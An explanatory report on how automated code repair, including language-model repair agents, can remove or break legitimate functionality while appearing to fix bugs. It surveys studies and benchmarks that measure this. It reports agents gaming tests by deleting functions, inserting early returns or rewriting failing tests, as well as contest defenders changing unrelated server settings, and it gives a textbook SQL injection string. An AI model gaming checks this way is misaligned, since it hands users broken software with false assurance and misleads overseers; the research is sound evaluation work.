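# Service disruption from autonomous code repair, and the tests and feedback that reduce it

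## What counts as a repair that disrupts a service

Automated program repair uses software to correct defects in other software. Early systems tried small edits until a program passed its tests. Most current systems are *repair agents*. These are language models with tools to read, edit and run code, and they fix bugs or security holes without a person approving each step. A repair can fail by leaving the defect in place. It can also fix the defect but destroy or corrupt legitimate behaviour that people were using, which is called *service disruption*.

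Take an invented shop whose website has an order search. A clerk types a customer's surname, the browser sends it to an address on the server (an *endpoint*), and the server pastes the name between quotation marks into a database query. Nothing stops a visitor from typing a quotation mark too. If someone sends `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x closes the name early, the rest becomes part of the query, and since 1 always equals 1 the database returns every order in the shop. This is an injection flaw. Four different patches (sets of edits to the code) all stop that request:

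- A correct fix sends the name to the database separately from the query, so that no character in it can act as a command.
- A deletion takes the endpoint out. The attacker now gets a "page not found" error, and so does the clerk.
- A letters-only filter refuses any name with a character outside A to Z. No quotation mark gets through, but neither does Smith-Jones.
- An exact-match guard refuses the string `x' OR '1'='1` and nothing else. An attacker who changes both 1s to 2s is back in.

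### The repair loop

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes how a repair agent usually produces a patch. A program called the harness gives the language model a command line, a file editor and sometimes web search, and lets it take repeated turns until it signals that it is done or runs out of budget. The agent starts with a bug report and a copy of the vulnerable code. Often it also gets a *proof-of-concept input*, which triggers the vulnerability. In the shop example, this is the string with the two 1s.

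The agent then finds the line that constructs the query, edits it, builds the program and tests the result. Testing usually means replaying the proof-of-concept input and running the *regression tests*, which existed before the repair and check that existing behaviour still works. If something fails, the agent edits the code again; otherwise it submits the patch. The agent in *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows a loop like this. It receives an attacker's report, locates the faulty file, applies a patch, and restarts the web application to check whether the service still runs and the vulnerability is fixed. It can retry up to three times.

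*Remediation feedback* is any information the agent receives about an attempted fix, such as a failed test, an attack that still works, a warning from a code checker, or a server that did not start. This feedback can miss a disruption. If an agent deletes the search endpoint and its only feedback is a replay of the attack, it sees the attack fail and stops, without learning that search no longer works.

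### Why a deletion passes

A test that replays an attack checks for one bad outcome, so it passes any program in which that outcome cannot happen, including one whose search page has been deleted. Deleting the page is also easy to get right, because it requires no understanding of how injection works. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, classes such deletion as specification gaming, in which an optimiser meets an objective as literally stated but misses its purpose.

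*Feature removal* is any change that clears a defect by deleting, emptying or disabling the function that contained it, even if no lines are deleted. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) examines a repair program that can only remove functionality. The program can delete a piece of code, make a condition constant so that only one branch ever runs, or insert an early return so that the rest of a function never runs. In the shop, a `return` at the top of the search function would disable search just as deleting the function would, but a reviewer looking for deleted lines would find none.

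A fuller check catches more faulty patches. The standard one, as described in *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), is to compile the patched program, try to reproduce the vulnerability, and run the project's tests. A patch that passes every automatic check applied to it is called a *plausible patch*, though it may still be incorrect. During development, Kim and colleagues noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned early, and that these often counted as plausible in projects with few functional tests. If their system had run all its agents in parallel and taken the first plausible patch, most of its patches would have come from these fast but bad agents.

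Suppose the shop has one regression test, a search for Smith. The four patches then fare as follows.

| Patch | Known attack | Regression test: Smith | Smith-Jones | Attack with 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | stopped | passes | works | stopped |
| Deletion | stopped | fails | broken | stopped |
| Letters-only filter | stopped | passes | broken | stopped |
| Exact-match guard | stopped | passes | works | gets through |

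The regression test catches the deletion, unless the agent also deleted the test. It misses the letters-only filter because Smith is all letters. Smith-Jones is a *benign input*, an ordinary input that does not trigger the defect and that the program should handle as before, but nobody at the shop had thought to write a test for it. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) particularly value benign inputs that run through the same code as the attack without triggering the defect, since a patch is most likely to have changed that code.

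Le and colleagues give two reasons why it matters if a benchmark passes a few deletions. A developer who installs such a patch gets a broken feature and false assurance, which the researchers consider worse than no fix. AI developers also increasingly train new models on attempts that passed, so scoring deletions as successes teaches those models to delete.

### Incomplete fixes and new vulnerabilities

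The exact-match guard is a bad patch because the attacker can still search, but it doesn't disrupt the service, because so can everyone else who could before. In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two problems by dividing a program's possible inputs into those it already handles correctly and those it gets wrong. *Incomplete fixing* means that the patch corrects only some of the inputs the program got wrong. *Regression introduction*, an older name for service disruption, means that the patch breaks some of the inputs the program handled correctly.

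A single patch can break one legitimate search and leave another broken. The original search crashed on the name O'Brien because the apostrophe ended the name early, just as the attacker's quotation mark did. The letters-only filter blocks searches for Smith-Jones, which used to work, and searches for O'Brien still fail.

Real incomplete fixes are usually subtler than a guard against one string. *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security vulnerabilities, describes agents that harden a visible operation but leave an unsafe decision in a helper function, or that protect only one of several paths to the data. The agent's own tests can miss these gaps when a different check produces the expected rejection. Such a patch needs to be tested with more attacks, because more benign inputs would not expose the flaw.

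A repair can also introduce a new vulnerability. If the correct fix also wrote each search to a log file that anyone could download, the injection flaw would be gone and every search would work, but customers' names would be public. To count such cases, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, ran three security scanners on each changed file before and after the patch and kept only the new findings. They then required two of the three scanners to flag the same file, and checked the findings by hand. Across more than 20,000 issues from public software projects, patches by the model Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' own patches for the same issues. Such vulnerabilities need not disrupt service, so a disruption rate of zero is not evidence that a patch is safe.

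### The rates, and what to divide by

Suppose an agent attempts 100 repairs like the shop's. The defect is gone after 80 of them, but in 20 of those 80 the agent removed the feature. The 20 attempts that don't remove the defect leave the service unchanged.

- Defect-gone rate = attempts that clear the defect ÷ all attempts = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%
- Repair rate = attempts that clear the defect and keep the feature ÷ all attempts = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
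- Service disruption rate, of all attempts = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%
- Service disruption rate, of apparent fixes = 20 ÷ 80 = 25%

The gap between the defect-gone rate and the repair rate can be much wider than this. For one model working alone, Wynter measured a defect-gone rate of 80% and a repair rate of 45%.

Both disruption rates are valid, but they have different uses. The 25% rate matters to someone who installs every patch that stops the attack, because one in four of those patches will break something. The share of all attempts is usually more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks. The choice of rate can change which agent ranks higher. If a second agent appears to fix only 40 defects in 100 attempts and removes the feature in 12 of those 40, its disruption rate is lower than the first agent's per attempt (12% against 20%) but higher per apparent fix (30% against 25%).

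In real data too, the result can depend on how disruption is counted. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) compared an agent with and without a tool that points it to the tests a change might break. Each version attempted 100 tasks but sometimes produced no patch. Without the tool, 26 of 86 patches broke at least one test that had passed before; with it, 25 of 74 did. Disruption was therefore slightly more common with the tool as a share of patches (34% against 30%) but slightly less common as a share of tasks (25% against 26%). The total number of broken tests fell much more, from 562 to 155, because the harmful patches broke far fewer tests each on average.

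Some published figures use another denominator, the number of failed repairs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities (2026)*, a study of security holes in applications built around language models, found that 11.3% to 24.8% of failed repairs stopped the attack but broke benign functionality. Comparing that range with a share of all attempts requires knowing how many attempts failed.

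Huang and colleagues count a case as disrupted when both the attack and the service check fail. They divide the number of disrupted cases by the total number of cases.

service disruption rate = (cases where the attack fails and the service is broken) ÷ (all cases)

This is easy to calculate because it equals the defect-gone rate minus the repair rate, but it omits attempts that break the search and also leave the hole open. If 5 of the invented agent's 20 unsuccessful attempts had done that, the shop would have lost its search in 25 cases out of 100, and the formula would still give 20%.

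A disruption rate means little without the repair rate, because an agent that submits an empty patch every time would score 0% on disruption while repairing nothing. In a smaller experiment by Alonso and colleagues, an agent without their tool had a regression rate of 0% on 25 tasks, but it produced no patch on 15 of them.

Alonso and colleagues suggest combining the two rates into a net score: the share of issues resolved, minus the regression rate times a weight greater than 1, since breaking something usually does more harm than failing to fix something. With a weight of 2, the invented agent scores 60 − 40 = 20 points, and the idle agent scores 0. An agent with the same disruption rate but a repair rate of only 30% scores −10, so the shop would do better to leave its code alone. The score is handy, but the difficulty lies in choosing the weight, which should surely differ between a shop's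 order search and a hospital's login page.

### When removal is the right repair

All these rates depend on the assumption that the search page should exist. If the shop had retired the page and removed its link from the site but forgotten about the endpoint, deletion would be the best of the four patches, and the "correct" fix would preserve a page that no one uses.

Deleting code is sometimes the correct repair. Ginelli and colleagues cite a bug in a PHP text-comparison function that the developers fixed by deleting an `if` statement, and the removal-only program found an equivalent patch. Shen and colleagues mention that when a program releases the same block of memory twice, deleting the second release is an acceptable repair. How common this is depends on the bugs. Ginelli and colleagues found 52 failed builds where removing code made the tests pass, and removal was the correct fix in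 2 of them.

Removing a function can also be the right temporary repair. *Talos* (2017) is a system that disables vulnerable code until a proper patch is available. In trials on 11 known vulnerabilities, it kept the application secure every time, and in 8 of them all or most of the application's other functions still worked. A shop under attack on a Friday night might willingly go without its order search until Monday. Unlike in the earlier example of deletion, the owner has chosen to disable the search and knows it is down.

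So whether a removal counts as disruption depends on a standard of intended behaviour, and each available standard has a weakness. The old program is always available, but it is wrong wherever the bug affects it. It crashed on the name O'Brien, so a comparison with it would flag the correct fix as a change in behaviour. Yu and colleagues found this problem in automatically generated tests. The generator runs the buggy program and records its outputs as the expected ones, so some of the tests pass only if the bug is still there.

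A correct fix is a better standard, and Shen and colleagues compare every patch with one because proper repairs sometimes change behaviour on purpose. A new bug has no such fix yet, so they suggest comparing the patch with the old program instead, despite the weakness just described. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, which in the shop example meant only Smith.

The remaining option is a person's judgement, which is slow and expensive. The organisers of AIxCC, a US government competition for automatic repair systems, relied on it when they checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest. There may be no substitute for it in the case of the retired search page. The page is in the old program and the regression test still exercises it, so a comparison with either would flag its deletion as a loss. Only someone at the shop knows that the page is no longer wanted.

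## GenProg and Kali: early repair programs that passed tests by deleting code

Repair programs removed features long before language models could write patches. The main method in the 2010s was *generate-and-validate* repair, in which a program proposes an edit, runs the project's tests on the edited code, and keeps the edit if every test passes. Otherwise, it tries another edit. The tests are its only information about what the software should do.

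GenProg, which Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), became the usual baseline. It starts with a faulty C program, at least one test that fails because of the fault, and regression tests that pass. It first weights each statement to decide where to edit. A statement that runs only in the failing tests gets a weight of 1, one that also runs in passing tests gets 0.1, and one that no test reaches gets 0. GenProg then picks a statement at random according to these weights and, with equal probability, deletes it, inserts another statement before it, or replaces it. Inserted statements are always copied from elsewhere in the same program, because GenProg can't write new code.

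GenProg searches for patches by imitating natural selection. It keeps a population of 40 patches, scores each by the tests it passes, and recombines the better ones. It stops when a patch passes every test or after ten generations. Le Goues and colleagues ran it on 105 defects from eight open-source projects and reported repairs for 55, at an average cloud computing cost of $7.32 per repair.

Two later programs reused GenProg's defects and testing code. RSRepair replaced the evolutionary search with a random one, and its developers reported repairs for all 24 defects they tried. AE works through every possible single edit in turn, skipping any it recognises as equivalent to an earlier one. Its developers reported repairs for 54 of GenProg's 105 defects.

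### The 2015 re-examination

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests on the published patches. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches passed, along with 44 of the 120 RSRepair patches they examined and 27 of AE's 54.

The cause was in the code that ran the tests. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP. GenProg's testing code ran that script on the newly patched copy of PHP, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script too. The testing code then checked only a part of the exit status that a crash leaves at zero, so it recorded a pass. For 73 of the 78 tests for the image library libtiff, the script checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, so a patch could pass while producing the wrong image.

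Most of the plausible patches, meaning those that properly passed the tests, were still incorrect. Qi and colleagues judged 5 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches correct, 4 of RSRepair's 44 and 3 of AE's 27. They also found that most plausible patches, however complicated they looked, had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. This was true of 104 of the GenProg patches, 37 of the RSRepair patches and 22 of the AE patches.

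All five correct GenProg patches were deletions too. That leaves 99 wrong deletions among the 110 plausible patches, or 90%. This isn't quite a service disruption rate, because a wrong deletion can leave legitimate behaviour intact. For instance, some patches removed code that frees memory, so the program wastes memory but may never stop working.

Other patches did obvious harm. The file compression program gzip handled one particular case incorrectly. A test covered that case, but none covered ordinary decompression, and the patches left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, a check meant to prevent an integer overflow was firing when it shouldn't. One test triggered this error, but no test covered a real overflow. The patches deleted the check, which reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

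### A program that only deletes

If nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches were deletions, a program that only deleted code might do as well. Qi and colleagues built Kali, the removal-only program described earlier, to do just that.

Kali ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the defect and takes the top 500. It first tries making conditions constant, then inserting early returns, then deleting statements, and accepts a patch that passes every test. These changes produce fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect, and when a plausible patch existed, Kali typically found it in tens of minutes. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty testing code before running Kali.

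| Program | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali matched or beat all three on both counts. Its repair rate was still only 3%, and Qi and colleagues did not recommend it for fixing bugs. They suggested that developers use its patches as clues to where a defect is.

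The results of the comparison reflect the benchmark as well as the repair programs. By the researchers' count, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in what the software did, not bugs. One of GenProg's two successes was of this kind. Python's developers had decided to drop support for two-digit years, and their change removed 17 lines that turned 70 into 1970. GenProg removed the same 17 lines, which was correct because the tests were for a version without the feature.

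### A correct deletion and a wrong one

GenProg's other success was the bug in PHP's text-comparison function, `substr_compare`, mentioned earlier as a case where deletion is correct. The function compares part of one string with another. A caller gives it two strings, a starting position in the first, and the number of characters to compare. Qi's thesis of the same title (2015) reproduces the code, which contained this check:

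```
if (len > s1_len - offset) {
    len = s1_len - offset;
}
```

Here `len` is the number of characters the caller requested, and `s1_len - offset` is the number remaining in the first string after the starting position. If `len` is larger, the check lowers it.

Suppose a caller compares four characters of "abcde", starting at the c, with "cdef". Only three characters remain, so the check lowers the comparison length to three. The function then compares "cde" with the first three letters of "cdef" and reports a match. Without the check, it compares up to four characters and reports a difference, because only "cdef" has an f.

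The developers fixed the bug by deleting the check, which Qi describes as obsolete. GenProg deleted it too. Kali left it in place but added `&& !1` to the condition. Since `!1` is always false, the line inside never runs, so all three patches have the same effect.

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (Martinez, Durieux and colleagues, 2015) describes a bug in Commons Math, a Java mathematics library. A function that should return an array of random samples crashed when a sample's type didn't match the array's type. The developers changed the array's type. jKali, a Java version of Kali, instead deleted the line that puts each sample into the array, so the function no longer crashed but returned an array with no samples in it. The patch passed the whole test suite because the relevant test checked only that the array had length 1.

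In both cases the repair program deleted code and the tests passed, so the test results don't distinguish the correct patch from the wrong one.

### The same pattern in Java

The mathematics bug comes from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Martinez and colleagues ran jKali, Nopol (which repairs faulty conditions) and a Java version of GenProg on 224 of these bugs. At least one of the three repair programs found a test-passing patch for 47 bugs. The researchers then spent more than ten working days reading all 84 patches. They judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 12 without knowing more about the software. The correct patches fixed 9 bugs, or 4% of the 224.

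jKali patched 22 bugs, and one of those patches was correct. The Java GenProg did better than its C original, with 5 correct patches out of 27, and some of these were more than deletions. One added a missing argument to a function call, exactly as the developers had. Deletion was therefore not the only thing such a search could find, though most of its patches were still wrong.

Benchmarks like these may exaggerate how often deleting code makes tests pass. Ginelli and colleagues studied failures from ordinary development, where a server builds a project and runs its tests after each change. They started with 14,132 failed builds of Java projects, kept those with exactly one failing or crashing test, and discarded any that didn't fail the same way when rerun. This left 1,918 builds from 674 projects. jKali found a test-passing patch for 52 of them, or 2.7%, whereas Kali had found one for 26%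 of the 105 C defects.

Ginelli and colleagues attribute the gap to the small size of the older collections and the way their builders chose the bugs. Deletions that passed the tests were much rarer among everyday failures but hardly more trustworthy, since only 2 of the 52 were correct.

The researchers looked into why the other 50 had passed.

- In 24 builds the tests were too weak. One patch deleted the line that attached headers to a web request, and the test looked only at the status code that came back.
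- In 11 the failing test was flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It happened to pass after an irrelevant edit.
- In 9 the test itself was wrong. One expected a speed of 10 where the right value was 0. The patch made the comparison function treat any two reports as equal, so the wrong value no longer mattered.
- In 6 the deletion stopped the test from reaching its own check. One test examined a record's priority only if the record had one, and the patch stopped the program from storing priorities.

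In the flaky cases, the edit had nothing to do with the test result, so they are not really examples of a test passing because code was deleted. Excluding them, 39 of 41 removal patches were wrong. Running the failing test several times before accepting a patch would be an easy way to catch most flaky cases.

The developers' own fixes support this. In 19 of the 52 builds they changed the tests and not the program, and in 6 they removed code or reverted an earlier change. Only 2 of jKali's removals were correct, so even when removing code was the right idea, it must usually have removed the wrong code. Its patches also did not locate faults very well. They overlapped with the developers' edits in only 4 of the 14 builds where the developers had changed the program and the comparison was possible. Qi and colleagues had more encouraging results with the C programs, where Kali often changed the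 same line or function as the developers.

A removal patch is more useful for finding gaps in the tests than for fixing the bug. If jKali can disable a function and every test still passes, the tests don't check what that function does, and a developer can add a test for it.

### Overfitting, and what better tests change

A patch *overfits* the test suite when it passes the tests used to find it but fails on other inputs. The term comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely but do badly on new ones. Both a deletion and the shop's exact-match guard can overfit.

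*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting on 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. GenProg and RSRepair searched for patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers scored the patches on the generated tests. For both repair programs, the median patch passed 75% of these held-out tests.

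The student's version may already have failed some of the same tests, so the patches didn't necessarily break a quarter of each program. Comparing results before and after patching is more informative. When a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to reduce the number of held-out tests it passed than to increase it. Such tools are therefore riskiest to use on working software, because it has the most functionality to break.

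Smith and colleagues also gave the tools only 25%, 50% or 75% of the instructor's tests. Patches found with more of the tests did better on the held-out set, and the relationship was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but weak. Patches found with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches found with the generated tests did on the instructor's, so adding generated tests may help less than adding the same number of carefully written ones.

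Qi and colleagues tried something similar on the large C programs, with less success. They corrected the testing code, added tests that exposed each wrong GenProg patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. They added two more tests to expose those, and GenProg then found no patches.

The two results are compatible. Stronger tests raise the average quality of the remaining patches by rejecting bad ones, but they can't supply a good patch that the search can't find. In this report's terms, stronger tests reduced disruption in Qi and colleagues' experiment without increasing the repair rate.

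Language models still produce overfitting patches. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) attributes 16.38% of the language-model repair errors it examines to such patches. In one case, Claude's patch avoided the test failure without making a copying function work as intended.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Kali found plausible but incorrect patches for 24 of the 105 C defects. For those defects, a harmful or useless removal of code would pass the projects' own tests, whether it came from a search program, a language model or a developer.

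GenProg's design made it unusually likely to delete code. A third of its basic edits were deletions, and it most often edited statements that ran only in the failing tests. No regression test runs those statements, so deleting one will rarely make a regression test fail.

GenProg could not produce most of the correct fixes. Qi and colleagues cite a later repair program, SPR, whose possible edits included a correct patch for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg could make only 3 of those patches. Its scoring also gave the search little guidance, because most of the defects had a single failing test, and a patch either passed that test or scored no better than the original program.

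A repair agent built on a language model can write new code, read the bug report and work out what a function is for, so it may write a proper fix even where the tests would accept a deletion. It can also take shortcuts that GenProg could not, such as rewriting the failing test. GenProg's 90% figure therefore can't serve as an estimate for agents, whose rate could be higher or lower. Kim and colleagues' early-returning agents show that some do remove functions, but measuring how often requires experiments on agents.

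## Attack and defence contests: patching a service that must stay up

In an attack-and-defence contest, agents repair services while they are running. Every team receives a server with the same vulnerabilities. Each team tries to break into the other servers while repairing its own, and proves a break-in by submitting a *flag*, a secret text that the organisers have planted on each server. The organisers' scoring server regularly connects to every team's services and deducts points if one is down or corrupted, because otherwise the safest defence would be to switch the service off.

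### The availability check

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) built a contest for AI agents and give its rules in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. Every 60 seconds, the scoring server checks whether each service responds, whether it functions and whether its flags are intact. The server then records one of five statuses, shown here with examples from the invented shop.

| Status | Meaning | In the shop | Points |
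|---|---|---|---|
| OK | Works, with its flags intact | A search for Smith returns his orders | +13 |
| MUMBLE | Works only partly | The home page loads but the search fails | −5 |
| DOWN | Cannot be reached | The web server doesn't start | −5 |
| CORRUPT | Works, but flags are missing or changed | The site is fine, but the defender deleted the planted file | −10 |
| ERROR | The checker itself failed | The scoring server crashed during its search | none listed |

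A service that passes all 20 checks in a 20-minute match earns 260 points, and one that is down throughout loses 100. This 360-point gap exceeds the 300 points an opponent can gain by capturing both flags on the server, so switching a service off for the whole match isn't worthwhile.

Polling can catch failures that tests of the code alone would miss, such as a server that never came back after a restart. But it covers only what the checker tries. If the checker just loads the shop's home page, the status stays OK even when a patch deletes the search. If it searches for Smith, it misses the letters-only filter, as the shop's regression test did. A 20-second outage will usually fall between two polls. A status of DOWN also doesn't show whether the cause was the defender's patch, an intruder or an unrelated fault.

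### 23 matches between AI teams

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reports 23 matches on Hack The Box, a security training platform. Each match set two AI teams against each other for 15 minutes, for 46 teams in all. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrator access to its server. It was told to patch vulnerabilities without breaking the services and to back up files before changing them, and was warned that availability checks were running.

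| Outcome | Teams | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access to the opponent's server | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched, and the services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender patched, services stayed available, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Patching was significantly more common than breaking in (p = 0.019). When the services also had to stay up, the defenders' lead disappeared, and neither of the stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. With only 46 teams, this lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that attack and defence are equally hard. The 95% confidence interval for the 23.9% figure runs from 14% to 38%. The comparison also may not apply in other settings, since *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found that whether attack or repair does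 better depends on the software, the AI system and the type of weakness.

The last drop, from 11 teams to 7, has little to do with disruption. It partly reflects the opponent's skill, because a server counted as defended even if the opponent never found the vulnerability.

### How much of the first drop is disruption?

Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 (56%) lost availability points, which is 30% of all teams. Teams could have lost these points for several reasons other than service disruption, so neither percentage is necessarily a service disruption rate.

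Balassone and colleagues report that defenders often changed settings unrelated to a vulnerability, such as those for remote login. The agent caused the resulting outages, but not through its patch. In 4 of the 14 cases, the opponent had also broken in and might have damaged the service. Temporary outages counted even when the defender fixed the service it had broken. Five of the 14 teams kept at least 167 of the 200 availability points, and one scored zero.

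In the match results, 7 of the 21 teams that made no patch still lost points, and 5 of those 7 had no break-in. On one server, neither team patched anything or suffered a break-in, yet they scored 0 and 40 out of 200.

Of the teams that patched, 56% lost points, compared with 33% of those that didn't. If 33% is a fair baseline, patching explains the outages of about 6 of the 25 teams that patched. The difference could also be due to chance (chi-square test, p ≈ 0.12). Comparing the two teams within a match removes the differences between servers, but only seven matches had one team that patched and one that didn't. The team that patched had lower availability in four of them, equal availability in two and higher availability in one. Patching probably caused some of the outages, but 23 matches are too few to tell how many, and Hack The Box closed this type of contest in June 2025.

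The true figure could also be higher than 56%, because the checks may have missed some disruption. In one match, a defender made three repairs and kept full availability. One repair removed a debugging option from a reporting service and left the reports working. Another changed a countdown page that had let visitors choose which function the server ran, limiting the choice to three date and time functions. Those may well be all the page needed. But if a legitimate link used a different function, the page would now reject it, and the service's status would change only if the checker tried that link.

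The agents weren't entirely on their own, either. People sometimes had to redirect them, so a fully autonomous team might have done worse.

### Giving the defender its own status

As a simple form of remediation feedback, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues let each defending agent look up its service's current status and told it to do so regularly. They ran 20-minute matches on ten services, with their own model, alias1, playing against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Services still frequently had a status of MUMBLE or DOWN.

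They published timelines of the statuses but no disruption rate, and they had no comparison group of defenders without the lookup. The feedback may therefore have helped without preventing every outage. An agent that sees MUMBLE learns that something is broken, but not which function broke or which edit broke it. A failed test would usually narrow that down. Huang and colleagues, whose system the next section describes, instead give the defender a new attack report in each of several rounds.

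### BountyBench: health checks plus the project's tests

Agents did much better on *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 40 vulnerabilities in 25 open-source systems. Companies had paid outside researchers for reporting these vulnerabilities. In the patch task, the agent receives details of one vulnerability, the code, and a running copy of the system. It edits the code and submits a patch. The evaluator then restarts the system with the patch applied, checks a set of *invariants*, and replays the attack. The patch succeeds if the invariants hold and the attack fails.

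Invariants are conditions that must hold for the system to work. They include unit and integration tests, which the agent can read, and checks on the running server and its database, which the agent never sees. Their stated purpose is to rule out trivial patches, such as deleting all the code.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Any user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. A successful patch added the condition `and org_id = $orgId` to the database command, so that users can delete only their own organisation's projects. Removing the delete function would also have stopped the attack, but the invariants include tests of how users create and manage projects, which should detect that the function is missing.

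Zhang and colleagues tested three commercial coding set-ups (Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex CLI with two different models) and five simpler agents of their own that could only type commands into a terminal. They list the patches that stopped the attack but failed an invariant, so readers can calculate both disruption rates.

| Agent | Attack stopped (of 40) | Invariants also held | Disrupted, of all tasks | Disrupted, of apparent fixes |
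|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3 | 39 | 36 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 39 | 36 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 35 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34 | 24 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 34 | 20 | 35.0% | 41.2% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 26 | 20 | 15.0% | 23.1% |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 18 | 27.5% | 37.9% |
| Custom, o3 | 20 | 14 | 15.0% | 30.0% |

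The three commercial set-ups had repair rates of 87.5% to 90%. The model alone doesn't explain their lead, since with o3, 8% of Codex CLI's apparent fixes broke something, against 30% of the custom agent's. The gap was similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the custom agent used a version with extended reasoning. Zhang and colleagues credit the commercial agents' editing tools. Codex CLI, for example, checks that an edit is valid before applying it and returns a clear error if it isn't. The custom agents often wrote scripts to change the code, and one spent many turns trying to get its own patch to apply. The custom agents were also limited to 50 turns.

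Most of the damage was partial. The commercial set-ups produced 11 patches that stopped the attack but failed the invariants. In 4 of these, at least one test suite returned no score, probably because the patched program couldn't run. In the other 7, the tests ran and some failed. A custom agent's patch to PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning library, passed the server health check, so a contest checker that tested only whether the server was up would have recorded OK. The patch also passed all 33 interface tests, but it failed 7 of the 50 core tests.

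Even these rates could be too low. Each agent had up to three attempts per task and needed only one success, so someone who installed the first patch would probably see more disruption. The invariants also vary in strength, from 10,572 tests for scikit-learn, another machine-learning library, to a single check for the image library GluonCV. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that patches may break things the invariants don't cover.

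### EVMbench: when the agent must find the flaw

The results look worse still in EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026. It covers smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In its patch task, the agent must edit a set of contracts so that the attacks fail and the original tests still pass. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 41.5%. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) that removing subtle vulnerabilities while keeping full functionality is still challenging.

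The score of 41.5% does not show that more than half the patches broke something, because an agent in EVMbench also fails if it misses the vulnerabilities. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point to an experiment from the original benchmark in which GPT-5.2 was told which mechanism was broken and scored 90.2%. They considered patching so dependent on detection that they left it out of their own tests. Even if every remaining failure in that experiment had broken a test, the detected disruption would be below 10%. OpenAI's remark about functionality may still be right for the subtlest flaws, but the 41.5% score is poor evidence for it.

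### Why the figures differ so much

Having to find the flaw first also explains a large part of the gap between the contest and BountyBench. Defenders in the contest identified a vulnerability in 28 of 46 cases, and in 25 of those 28 (89%) they patched at least one. That rate is close to the best results on the other two benchmarks, although Balassone and colleagues judged patches from the agents' logs and didn't replay an attack against each one.

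The larger difference is in how often patching broke something. Among teams that patched, 56% lost availability, whereas the commercial agents in BountyBench broke an invariant in only 8% to 13% of their apparent fixes. The contest's checks were probably less thorough than BountyBench's test suites, so stricter checking is unlikely to explain the extra losses. The most likely reason is that the contest scored the whole repair process, while BountyBench scored only the final code. A BountyBench agent can crash the program repeatedly while working on a fix, because the evaluator restarts everything from the final code. In a contest, each crash can lose the team points. The defender is also changing a whole live server, where a mistake in the login settings does as much harm as one in the code, and an opponent may be interfering with it.

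The 15-minute limit probably matters less than it seems, because the commercial agents averaged 8 to 13 minutes across all kinds of BountyBench task. However, a contest defender also had to find the flaws within the limit. The contest used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet with which Claude Code did well on BountyBench.

Which of the two measures better suits an autonomous repair agent depends on where the agent works. If it edits a copy and a separate system installs the finished patch, BountyBench is the closer match. An agent with administrator access to the live server faces the same risks as in the contest. Giving it a copy to work on would remove many of them.

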